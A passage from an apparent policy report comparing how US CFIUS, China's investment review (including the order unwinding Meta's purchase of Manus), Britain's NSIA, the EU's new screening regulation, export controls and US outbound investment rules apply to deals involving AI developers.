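The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposes rules for entering the program. An investor must have filed at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. It must not have misled CFIUS or materially broken an agreement in the past five years. No adversary government may hold more than 10 percent of it or appoint a director. The investor cannot knowingly use equipment from companies on certain US restricted lists. This could be the hardest rule for some Gulf investors to meet, because Huawei, a Chinese company on one of those lists, has sold network equipment widely in the region.

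The argument for a fast track is mostly that it would save staff time. CFIUS has approved more than 90 percent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70 percent of them in the first phase. Japanese, French, Israeli and German buyers filed the most deals involving critical technology in 2025. If officials did not have to work out who owns a familiar Japanese company each time it filed, they could spend longer on difficult cases.

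In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, Swift and Soh (2026), two researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argue that the problem to solve is hidden ownership rather than slow approval. They think a voluntary program reaches only investors who are willing to disclose their ownership. One of their examples is Canyon Bridge, a Delaware company with an office in Silicon Valley. It offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor in 2016, using money from the Chinese state, and President Trump blocked the deal in 2017.

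CFIUS can review a purchase by a foreign-controlled American shell company, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that such a shell lets an adversary bypass CFIUS entirely. One of the two divestment orders the paper counts for 2025 was against HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by Chinese citizens. But officials have to find out who is behind a shell, and a fast track for investors who volunteer that information does not help them do it.

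Investors also have complaints. The law firm Freshfields thinks the program "Needs a Major Rethink", partly because its benefits are unclear. CSIS points out that the questionnaire can speed up only the assessment of threat, because officials still have to examine each target's vulnerability. This probably limits the time saved in AI deals considerably, since the Treasury may know a Japanese conglomerate very well and still need weeks to find out what a developer's newest model can do.

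### Two Gulf investors in AI chips

The public record of CFIUS's AI cases is mostly press reports and company announcements. Two cases involve Gulf investors and American startups that design AI chips.

Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI in 2022. Rain was developing chips loosely modeled on the brain, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early investor. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. CFIUS records no presidential decisions for 2022 or 2023, so the fund must have sold without a formal order. Neither side published the reasons.

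The second investor was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 agreed to buy $335 million of shares in Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips. G42 was also Cerebras's main customer, accounting for 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024. American officials had worried for years about G42's links to Chinese companies, and in late 2023 G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware.

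Cerebras and G42 filed a voluntary notice with CFIUS. They then changed the deal to give G42 only nonvoting shares, and withdrew the notice because they believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over such a purchase. The uncertainty still delayed Cerebras's plan to go public. On March 31, 2025, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale.

The change of president may partly explain the different outcomes, but G42 had already spent more than a year distancing itself from China, and its shares carried no votes. The clearance also covered only the investment. Cerebras still needed export licenses to send its advanced chips to the Emirates, so the government could still block those shipments. Rain had no comparable business with its Saudi investor.

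### Jupiter Systems and the value of a late order

In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible deals that nobody had reported to it, looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. It finds such deals through sources such as tips, press reports, commercial databases and intelligence, sometimes long after the purchase.

Suirui, a Chinese video-conferencing company, bought Jupiter Systems in February 2020. Jupiter, based in California, makes video wall systems for control rooms, and its customers include military and critical infrastructure operators. On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days, subject to extension. In February 2026, the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the suit as the first of its kind.

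Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years by the time of the order. A sale would still achieve much of what officials wanted. Their stated concern was that someone could compromise Jupiter's products, and a new owner would control future designs and software updates. Engineers could also inspect the equipment already in use. But a sale would not recover any technical documents or customer information that Suirui may have copied.

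At an AI developer, more of the damage would come from what the buyer had already taken. A divestiture order would keep the former owner away from the next model, and after five years that might be worth a lot. The old weights would have lost most of their commercial value by then, but they would be just as capable. A copy of a model that could help someone design a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2031, even if defenses had improved. The former owner would probably have used lessons about how to train models in its own work within months, and a court would struggle to identify those lessons, let alone order their return.

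This makes the first weeks of a review unusually important. CFIUS can impose temporary conditions while it examines a deal, as it did for two notices filed in 2025. It could use them to bar a new owner from accessing a developer's model weights before deciding anything else, but only if it knows about the deal.

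## Investment screening in China, Britain and the European Union

Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years when the United States ordered a sale. China moved much faster against Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. Four months after the companies announced the deal, China ordered them to undo it, and Manus was independent again by September 2026. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of China's investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Britain and the European Union can also reverse deals, but their rules define more clearly which deals are covered.

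### How Meta came to own Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web, writing code and preparing reports. The name also refers to the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, which is not a frontier AI developer. 宋 (2026) explains in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Manus runs on other companies' models and open-source technology. Meta was buying a product, a team and customers, not the weights of a frontier model.

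Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an essay by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the company to a software business that its founder, Xiao Hong, started in Wuhan, China, around 2015. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, reportedly built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023.

Manus launched in March 2025 and quickly became famous. Within weeks the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its roughly 120 staff in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

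On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but most press estimates were between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus* begins on January 8, 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, data transfers and investment abroad. The authorities also barred Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to KOCPC's *China's NDRC Officially Blocks It! Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus Prohibited* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site.

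On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, issued a one-sentence order prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and telling the parties to withdraw from the deal. The commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

### Why China claimed authority over a Singapore company

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) runs China's investment screening with the Ministry of Commerce. Their *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which took effect in January 2021, require the parties to file before a foreign investor invests in a defense-related business or gains "actual control" of a company in certain important sectors, including key technologies and important internet services. Control can mean significant influence over a company's decisions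 on staff, finance or technology, so a minority stake may be enough.

Chinese officials have 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs a review and 30 for a general review. If the general review raises concerns, they have another 60 for a special review, which they can extend. If they find that a completed deal affects national security, they can make the investor sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The parties cannot appeal the decision.

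It is less clear how these rules apply when an American company buys a Singaporean one. Chinese law covers "indirect" foreign investment in China, and lawyers disagree about what made the Manus deal indirect. O'Melveny, a law firm, says a deal between foreign companies may trigger a review if the target has a Chinese subsidiary. Dechert, another law firm, points to an engineering team in China. That team appears to have left China by December, so its earlier location may have mattered more to the review.

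Chambers proposes a broader theory. The order refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a Singapore company, which suggests that officials saw the product, technology and team as a single thing that began in China and stayed the same after it moved. On this theory, China's authority did not come from the sale to Meta, which only prompted officials to review the earlier move. CFIUS, by contrast, needs a US business at the time of the deal.

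China also needed a way to make Meta comply. It could not seize shares in a Singapore company, but it had power over the founders while they were in China and over any business they still had there. Meta also earns a lot of money from Chinese advertisers. It is unclear which of these mattered most, but together they probably explain why Meta gave up the company even though no American or Singaporean court had told it to sell.

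### How the companies undid the deal

By June 11, Meta had cut Manus off from its internal systems, stopped exchanging data with it, and told staff to stop using it, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The two companies had evidently gone some way toward combining, since their systems were connected and Meta's employees were using Manus in their own projects.

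To buy Manus back from Meta, its founders held early talks in May about raising around $1 billion from outside investors. InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that this could have led to a joint venture in China and a listing in Hong Kong. 宋 reports that Tencent, ZhenFund and other earlier investors eventually bought the company.

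On August 11, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent and would delete everything certain users had generated since December 29, the day of the Meta deal. Those users had until August 23 to back up their work. The company attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" but did not identify them, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

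TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that the original founders were running Manus again by early September. The company raised more than $500 million in October. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars, lists the investors as Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. All of them are Chinese or invest mainly in China. China had only prohibited a foreign acquisition, but the result was a company whose main backers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing.

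The order changed who owned Manus, but it is much harder to tell what Meta kept. For more than five months, Meta's engineers could study the product from the inside, and its managers could learn what customers were paying for. Public accounts of the separation cover user data and access to systems, but not what Meta's staff had learned. Chambers doubts that companies can ever fully restore the earlier situation once they have shared data and merged teams.

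The loss was probably modest, since 宋 considers Manus's technical framework fairly easy to copy anyway. But at a frontier AI developer, five months would be more than enough to copy the weights.

宋 argues that Manus also missed its best opportunity during its months under Meta, because the large model developers built agents into their own products in that time.

### The arguments over the order

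China has given little official justification. The NDRC cited only "laws and regulations", and none of the questions the Ministry of Commerce raised in January led to a published finding. An argument based on export controls might have been difficult to make because, according to Chambers, the entry in China's export catalogue on speech and AI interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

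Chambers makes a fuller case for China, arguing that startups there benefit from vast amounts of data, relatively cheap engineers, good infrastructure and low-cost electricity. If founders can use these to build a product, then move the company abroad and sell it to a large American company, China pays part of the cost and gets little of the benefit. This is a reasonable argument for industrial policy, but it does not show that Meta's ownership of an agent built on other companies' models would have endangered China's security.

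The main argument against the order is that nobody can tell in advance which companies it puts at risk. Chambers, though broadly sympathetic, concedes that it is hard to say how much of a connection to China is enough to put a company at risk. A founder who expects to need Beijing's permission to sell also has a reason to leave before hiring any engineers there, which would defeat the order's purpose.

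The decision gives no reasons and cannot be appealed, which makes the uncertainty worse. Chambers responds that companies can consult officials before filing, change the deal or accept conditions, so a prohibition usually means that talks have failed. That may be true in general, but the published decision does not show whether officials offered Meta any conditions. The order also came less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. Without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much it was driven by security, industrial policy or diplomatic bargaining.

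Beijing has also tightened its control over other AI companies. InternetUA, again relaying other outlets, reports that Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance will need government approval to accept American investment, which US rules on funding Chinese AI already restrict. More researchers and executives at private companies now need permission to travel abroad. This information comes from press reports, so it is unclear how many other companies the requirements cover.

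Dechert interprets the publication of the Manus order as a warning that moving offshore, or hiring a team instead of buying its company, won't be enough to avoid review. If Dechert is right, China's screening could reach license-and-hire deals, which American screening usually misses.

### Britain's notification rules

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has been in force since January 2022. It applies to buyers of any nationality, so ministers can examine a British buyer they consider a security risk, whereas CFIUS has no such power over American buyers.

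A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that carries out specified activities in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, which include AI. Further notices are due when the stake passes 50 percent and when it reaches 75 percent. Such a deal is legally void if completed without approval.

Ministers can also examine, or "call in", deals that nobody had to notify. They can do this if the buyer gains material influence over a company's policy or acquires certain assets, in some cases by licensing them. If nobody notified the deal, ministers can call it in up to five years after completion, but they must act within six months of learning about it.

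The first check takes up to 30 working days. If ministers call the deal in, they have another 30 to review it, which they can extend by 45. Requests for information pause the deadline. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* puts the usual time for a complex deal at about 110 working days.

After a review, British ministers can clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or reverse it. In November 2022, they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had taken over in 2021.

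The British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up 15 percent, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). That is nearly four times as many filings as CFIUS received in 2025, although the American economy is much larger. The British total is high mainly because most notifications are compulsory and domestic buyers have to file too.

| British cases, April 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
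|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| of which mandatory | 1,135 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in | 54 |
| Deals called in that nobody had notified | 6 |
| Final orders (conditions or a prohibition) | 9 |
| Deals blocked outright | 1 |

The call-in figures come from the law firm Bristows. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) notes that final orders fell to nine from 17 the year before and suggests that the government may be becoming more selective. Nine orders are less than 1 percent of the deals reviewed. Paul, Weiss says that around 4 percent of filings ended in conditions or a prohibition, but that is roughly the share that ministers called in.

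### Britain's changing definition of AI

The definition of AI work in the 2021 regulations is an odd fit for frontier models. It covers companies that research AI, or develop products using it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cybersecurity. A developer of general-purpose models is therefore covered because of particular things its models can do. The developer of Mythos 5, for example, would probably qualify under cybersecurity.

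In July 2025, the British government proposed to add companies that create or improve AI capabilities, and to remove those that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. Some of the 25 respondents on AI objected that the draft would still cover routine business activities, and some recommended a threshold based on computing power.

In its March 2026 reply, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promises a narrower definition. It would cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, and would exclude the use of licensed third-party AI and routine business testing. The promised changes do not include a computing threshold. The government planned to put new regulations before Parliament later in 2026, and the old definition applies until they take effect.

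The change should spare many ordinary businesses from filing without exempting the most important AI developers. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would almost certainly remain covered. Google bought it in 2014, before the Act existed, but if Alphabet sold it today, even to another American company, the buyer would have to notify the British government.

### The European Union's new minimum

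EU countries screen foreign investment under their own laws. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* reported that 26 of the 27 had a system in force and that Cyprus's was due to start in April 2026. These systems vary widely in what they cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets a common minimum. It entered into force in July 2026, but most of it applies only from January 17, 2028. If a foreign company bought a European AI developer in 2027, mostly the existing rules would apply.

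AI is one of the sectors that every country will have to screen. A foreign investor will need approval before completing a deal if the target researches or develops either of two kinds of AI:

- general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category from the EU's AI Act, or systems based on them
- general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defense applications

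As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. Early summaries, including Mondaq's, mentioned only the space and defense category, but the final text covers systemic-risk models regardless of their use.

Because the rule includes the words "systems based on them", a European startup that built an agent on someone else's frontier model, as Manus did, would probably need approval before a foreign buyer could take it over. Read literally, the rule could cover thousands of small software companies. Britain, by contrast, is moving to exclude companies that merely use licensed AI. EU governments will have to decide how literally to apply the wording, and their decisions may differ.

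The investor must also gain "effective participation in the management or control" of the target. The regulation sets no percentage, though countries can add their own. Its preamble lists contracts and a supplier's leverage among the ways to gain such influence, which could matter to AI developers that depend on their cloud providers. Purely financial holdings are exempt. The regulation also covers purchases that a foreign company makes through a subsidiary in another EU country.

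In the European Union, the member state where the target company is established decides whether to allow a foreign investment. Other member states can comment and the European Commission can issue an opinion. The deciding state must consider these and explain any disagreement, but it can still approve the deal. If the French government wanted American money for a French AI developer, it could therefore approve an investment that worried Germany and the Commission. Under European merger control, by contrast, the Commission can block a deal itself.

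The first review can last up to 45 calendar days. The regulation sets no common time limit for the in-depth investigation that may follow. If a country concludes that a deal is likely to harm security or public order, it can impose conditions, such as limits on access to sensitive technology. It can prohibit or unwind the deal only if no other measure would be adequate. Unlike in China, the parties can challenge the decision in court.

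According to the preamble, approval has to come first because a foreign investor may gain irreversible access to sensitive information or critical technology as soon as the deal closes, making later action ineffective. The Manus case supports this reasoning.

### The three systems compared

CFIUS could review the earlier example of a state fund that buys 8 percent of a developer and gets an observer seat, but none of these three systems clearly covers it. In Britain, the stake is far below the 25 percent threshold, so ministers could act only if it gave the fund material influence. Officials in China would have to find that an observer with a small stake had significant influence over the company, and those in the EU would have to find that it took an effective part in running the company.

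| | China | Britain | European Union (from January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreign investor gains actual control in an important sector, or invests in a defense-related business | A buyer passes 25 percent of the shares or votes in a listed sector, including AI; ministers can call in other deals | A foreign investor gains an effective part in managing or controlling a company that develops listed AI |
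| Reach | Direct and indirect investment in China, which officials have applied to a Singapore company with Chinese origins | Companies active in Britain or supplying customers there; buyers of any nationality | Companies established in an EU country; foreign buyers and their EU subsidiaries |
| Deadline | 15, 30 and 60 working days for the three stages; officials can extend the last | 30 working days, then 30 more if called in, with a possible 45-day extension | 45 calendar days for the first review; no common limit for an in-depth investigation |
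| Power to reverse | Officials can order a sale and a return to the earlier situation; no appeal | Ministers can order a sale, usually within five years; a deal that skipped mandatory approval is void | The host country can unwind a deal, and has at least 24 months to act if the parties failed to file; courts can review the decision |

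## Foreign deals that CFIUS does not reach

Suppose a South Korean electronics group pays a frontier AI developer in California for a nonexclusive license to its model weights and training code, and hires 60 of the developer's best engineers. The group buys no shares and takes no board seat. It now has most of what a buyer of the whole company would want, but CFIUS may have no power to review the deal.

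The best-known license-and-hire deals had American buyers, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, so it is hard to know how CFIUS would treat one with a foreign buyer. The regulations do contain some examples of similar deals.

### When assets amount to a business

The rules on covered investments would not apply here, because they require the foreign person to acquire an equity interest. CFIUS would have to rely on the rules on control. Under the US Treasury's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, it can review a purchase of assets only if those assets make up a US business. The regulation has no formula for deciding when they do, but it gives hypothetical examples.

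| What the foreign company obtains | Can CFIUS review the deal as a purchase of control? |
|---|---|
| An empty warehouse | No |
| The warehouse with its staff, customer list, equipment and inventory software | Yes |
| A company's proprietary software | No |
| The software with customer lists, advertising material, trademarks, domain names and internet presence | Yes |
| A license to manufacture with important technology from a maker of armored personnel carriers | No |
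| The maker's entire carrier business, including factories, customer lists, technology and staff | Yes |

The Korean deal falls between these examples because it includes staff as well as software, but no customers, brand or premises. The group could also cite an example in which a foreign company builds a new plant in the United States, hires workers and buys the technology it needs. CFIUS cannot review that as a purchase of control, and a new AI lab in California might look much the same. But the company in the example arranges each of these things separately, while the Korean group gets its technology and engineers from one developer.

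CFIUS's best argument would probably rest on the example of a manufacturer that stopped production a week before a foreign company bought nearly all its assets. The manufacturer still counted as a US business because its employees, know-how and customer relationships went to the buyer. CFIUS could argue that the Korean group had likewise taken a working business and left a shell. The nonexclusive license makes this harder to argue, since the developer still owns its models and could hire new engineers.

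The examples are not binding. The Treasury Department describes them as informational and says they do not change the meaning of the rules. CFIUS can also review any deal whose structure is "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the statute. That provision would probably apply if two companies agreed on a purchase and then turned it into a license after their lawyers warned them about CFIUS. But companies have other reasons to prefer a license, such as speed or avoiding a startup's debts, and officials would have to show that the purpose was to evade CFIUS. A deal for the whole team and an exclusive license would run a real risk of review, though a deal for a dozen researchers and a nonexclusive license probably would not.

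### The clause Congress dropped

Congress considered closing much of this gap in 2017. On November 8, Senator John Cornyn of Texas introduced the bill that became the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), the 2018 law that gave CFIUS its powers over minority stakes. One clause of the original text, printed in the Congressional Record as *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2017), would have let CFIUS review any arrangement in which a US critical technology company supplied "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreign person, except through an ordinary customer relationship.

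The bill also defined critical technology more broadly than the final law. The bill's definition included emerging technologies that could be essential to keeping an American advantage over hostile countries, whether or not they were on an export control list. A frontier model would probably have qualified.

CFIUS could have exempted certain countries, such as those with a mutual defense treaty with the United States. South Korea has one, so the electronics group might have escaped review anyway. A Chinese or Emirati company would have been much less likely to escape it.

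It is less certain that the clause would have covered a license-and-hire deal. MacroPolo (2017) read it as covering joint ventures and presumably licenses, and as a rebuke to deals like the American chipmaker AMD's licensing of processor technology to a Chinese joint venture. But the bill left CFIUS to define "associated support", and engineers who resign and join the licensee are not obviously support from the developer. CFIUS would have had a stronger case if the developer had agreed to release them as part of the deal.

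Cornyn defended the clause at a January 2018 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019). He said that China pressured American companies into joint ventures to obtain their technology and the know-how to reproduce it, and that it had identified which technologies were "still in the cradle" and not yet subject to export controls. Cornyn wanted export controls to remain the first line of defense, with CFIUS as the second. His supporters included the secretaries of defense and the treasury and the software company Oracle.

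Much of the opposition came from business, and IBM made the most detailed case against the clause. Padilla (2018), an IBM vice president who had once overseen export controls at the Commerce Department, presented it in *CFIUS Reform*. He warned that the clause could cover the sale of a server with technical support to a bank in Singapore, or a database license for a Swiss drug company. CFIUS was handling about 250 cases a year, and he expected the clause to raise that to thousands or even tens of thousands. He also thought that unilateral U.S. restrictions would shift business to foreign competitors with equally good technology.

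The exception for ordinary customers should have covered both of Padilla's examples, but he pointed out that the bill did not define it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018) had a similar concern and described CFIUS under the bill as "a new export licensing agency". Padilla proposed updating the control lists instead, which the government had neglected to do. Commerce had been able to control emerging technologies quickly since 2012 but had rarely done so.

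The opponents prevailed on May 11, 2018, when the Senate Banking Committee circulated a draft without the clause, following long negotiations within the administration and with Congress, according to Covington (2018). The draft instead required agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" for Commerce to control. This requirement became section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The committee approved the revised bill unanimously, the American Action Forum reports, and both that bill and the Export Control Reform Act took effect on August 13.

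Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that Congress came to see the original clause as both too broad and too narrow. It would have subjected many harmless deals to review, but it would have covered only certain arrangements, so a company could have sold the same technology outright without review. Export controls apply to a technology however it changes hands, which is a good argument for them, provided the technology is on the list.

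### Export controls as a substitute

Suppose the developer's weights and training code were on the control list, and exporting them to South Korea required a license. Sending the weights to Seoul would then be an export. Letting a Korean engineer in California read the training code, or explaining its controlled details to the engineer in conversation, would be a deemed export.

Whether a deemed export needs a license depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The developer would need a license for a French engineer only if it would need one to send the same material to France. The rule does not apply to foreigners who have a US green card, asylum or refugee status. Many foreign researchers at AI companies could therefore see controlled technology without a license.

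Unlike CFIUS, the export rules do not treat a subsidiary incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, even if a foreign company owns all of it. The Korean group could have a Delaware subsidiary take the license and employ the engineers. Nothing would count as an export until someone sent the technology abroad or showed it to a foreign colleague. The subsidiary would have to keep the weights from its own parent, and officials would rely mostly on the subsidiary to enforce this.

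The weights have not been on the list since November 19, 2026, though everything above assumes that they are. Companies can generally send unlisted technology to most countries without a license. They still need one for embargoed countries such as Iran, for many companies on restricted lists, such as Huawei, and for certain uses, including foreign military intelligence. Outside those cases, the Korean group could receive the weights, the training code and years of unpublished research notes without a license. A Chinese company generally could too, if it was on no restricted list and had no military connection.

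Hiring the engineers would usually be legal too. Unwritten know-how can count as controlled technology, but only if it relates to an item on a control list. Even then, a researcher's general sense of which training methods work would be hard to control, because no government can easily check what people tell their new colleagues.

Commerce could still stop the transfer with a private letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but it would first have to learn of the deal. If no export license is required, nobody has to tell Commerce that a developer has licensed its weights or lost half its research team.

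Section 1758 has done little about this so far. In 2018, Akin Gump listed AI and machine learning among the technologies that people had suggested for new controls. Since then, the only control-list entry for model weights has been the short-lived one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump notes that Commerce could have imposed the same controls without section 1758. But Commerce had to decide which models were dangerous enough to list, and successive administrations disagreed.

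Cornyn's worry about technologies "still in the cradle" therefore looks justified for AI. The gap in export controls also weakens investment screening, because CFIUS uses those controls to decide which technologies are critical.

Padilla's objection about workload is still valid, because a rule covering every technology license would overwhelm CFIUS. But Congress could write a much narrower clause covering only licenses for the weights or training code of the most capable models. Few companies have such models and they rarely license the weights, so the clause would probably add only a handful of cases a year.

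### Britain's power over licenses

Under the National Security and Investment Act, British ministers can review deals for assets as well as businesses. These assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. The buyer needs only to gain a right to use the asset, or to use it more than before, so a license can qualify for review.

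In July 2022, the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision sensor technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The sensors, called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, process images themselves instead of sending them to a separate computer. According to the government's order, the technology had both civilian and military uses and could help build capabilities that might threaten British security. This was the first deal ministers blocked under the Act, and it did not involve buying any part of a company.

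CFIUS probably could not have reviewed the same deal at an American university. If a license to manufacture with armored vehicle technology is outside its jurisdiction, a license for an image sensor would be too. American officials would have had to rely on export controls, which would have worked only if the sensor was on a control list or the Chinese company was subject to restrictions.

Parties to an asset deal do not have to notify the British government, so ministers may not hear about it in time. The Act also does not treat employees as assets. If the Korean group made its deal with a developer in London, ministers could block the license but probably could not stop the engineers from changing jobs. Blocking the license would still be worthwhile, because without the weights the engineers would have to train a comparable model from scratch, which would take months and a great deal of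 computing power.

In principle, ministers could call in a license for an American developer's weights, because the Act covers foreign assets used to supply customers in Britain. The government would have to be very worried to try this against an American company.

### American investment in foreign AI companies

American investors can also strengthen a foreign AI developer by funding it. CFIUS does not review money that leaves the country. The outbound investment rule, in force since January 2, 2025, does this for investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. Part of the concern is that, besides providing money, a well-known American venture firm can introduce a startup to customers, help it recruit, and make other investors more willing to fund it.

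The US Treasury does not approve each deal in advance. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, allowed or "notifiable", meaning they can go ahead but must report it. They can usually file the report up to 30 days after the deal closes. According to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

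The rule covers some joint ventures with Chinese partners, so it partly replaces the clause that Congress dropped in 2018. It does not cover an ordinary license to a Chinese company if the American developer gets cash and no stake in return.

Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Treasury proposed new rules under the Act on October 22, 2026. The proposed rules use President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", and define it broadly enough to cover very ordinary AI.

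| | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI investments | Companies developing AI for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance purposes, or models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (10<sup>24</sup> if the training data is mainly biological sequences) | Companies developing any AI system |
| Notifiable AI investments | Companies developing certain other AI, such as systems for cybersecurity or controlling robots, or models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | None, because the prohibition would replace this tier |
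| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | The same, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) calls the AI provision significantly more restrictive than the current one. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the proposal drops the computing thresholds because AI is changing too fast for any single number to identify the advanced models. The new definition would include anything that runs on a model, from agent software to drones. It is much simpler to apply, but it would treat a company making a robot vacuum cleaner the same way as one training a frontier model.

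Some investments outside AI, such as those in makers of less advanced chips, would still be notifiable. These investments would be prohibited if the target or one of its affiliates appeared on certain US lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. American executives at foreign companies would also have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct.

The proposal would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. It would also exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). That presumably means publicly traded stock, since buying shares in private startups is one of the main things the program restricts. Recent enforcement has also covered small investments. In July 2026, Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's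 $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

The public has until December 7, 2026 to comment, and the COINS Act requires final rules by March 13, 2027. The current rule applies until then, and the new one would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. China has asked the United States to halt the expansion, saying it would damage economic ties (CNA's *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026)).

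### The inquiry into Benchmark and Manus

In spring 2025, Treasury examined Benchmark's investment in the AI startup Manus under the current rule. Rhodium Group says Treasury struggled to justify the review because Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore. How the inquiry ended is unclear.

The case was difficult because Treasury had to show that Manus was sufficiently Chinese, even though the group Benchmark was investing in included a Singapore company. Most of Manus's staff were still in China at the time, which would have helped Treasury. Treasury also had to show that Manus was developing a type of AI that the rule covered. Manus ran on other companies' models, so it may not have met any of the computing thresholds, and a general-purpose agent is not obviously a military or cybersecurity product.

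The proposal would make both points much easier to establish. Agent software would count as an AI system no matter who trained the model it uses. A company could count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever its official headquarters were, or if a Chinese citizen could direct its management. The proposal would probably have prohibited Benchmark's investment. If Manus's founders are still Chinese citizens, an American fund might be unable to invest even after the staff had left China.

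This would prevent another startup from avoiding the rule just by changing its address, but it might not reduce the startup's funding much. After leaving Meta, Manus raised its money from China-focused investors. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, because European and other foreign investors could otherwise fund the companies that Americans cannot.

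## US merger review of AI acquisitions

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a New York company whose website is the main place where developers share AI models. No foreign person controls Nvidia, so the deal is subject to merger review but not CFIUS review.

### Which deals the parties must report

Under the HSR Act, the parties to a large enough deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. The filing thresholds usually rise each year. Those below, from Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*, apply to deals that close on or after February 17, 2026.

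| Value of the deal | Do the parties have to file? |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if one party has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other has roughly ten times as much |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

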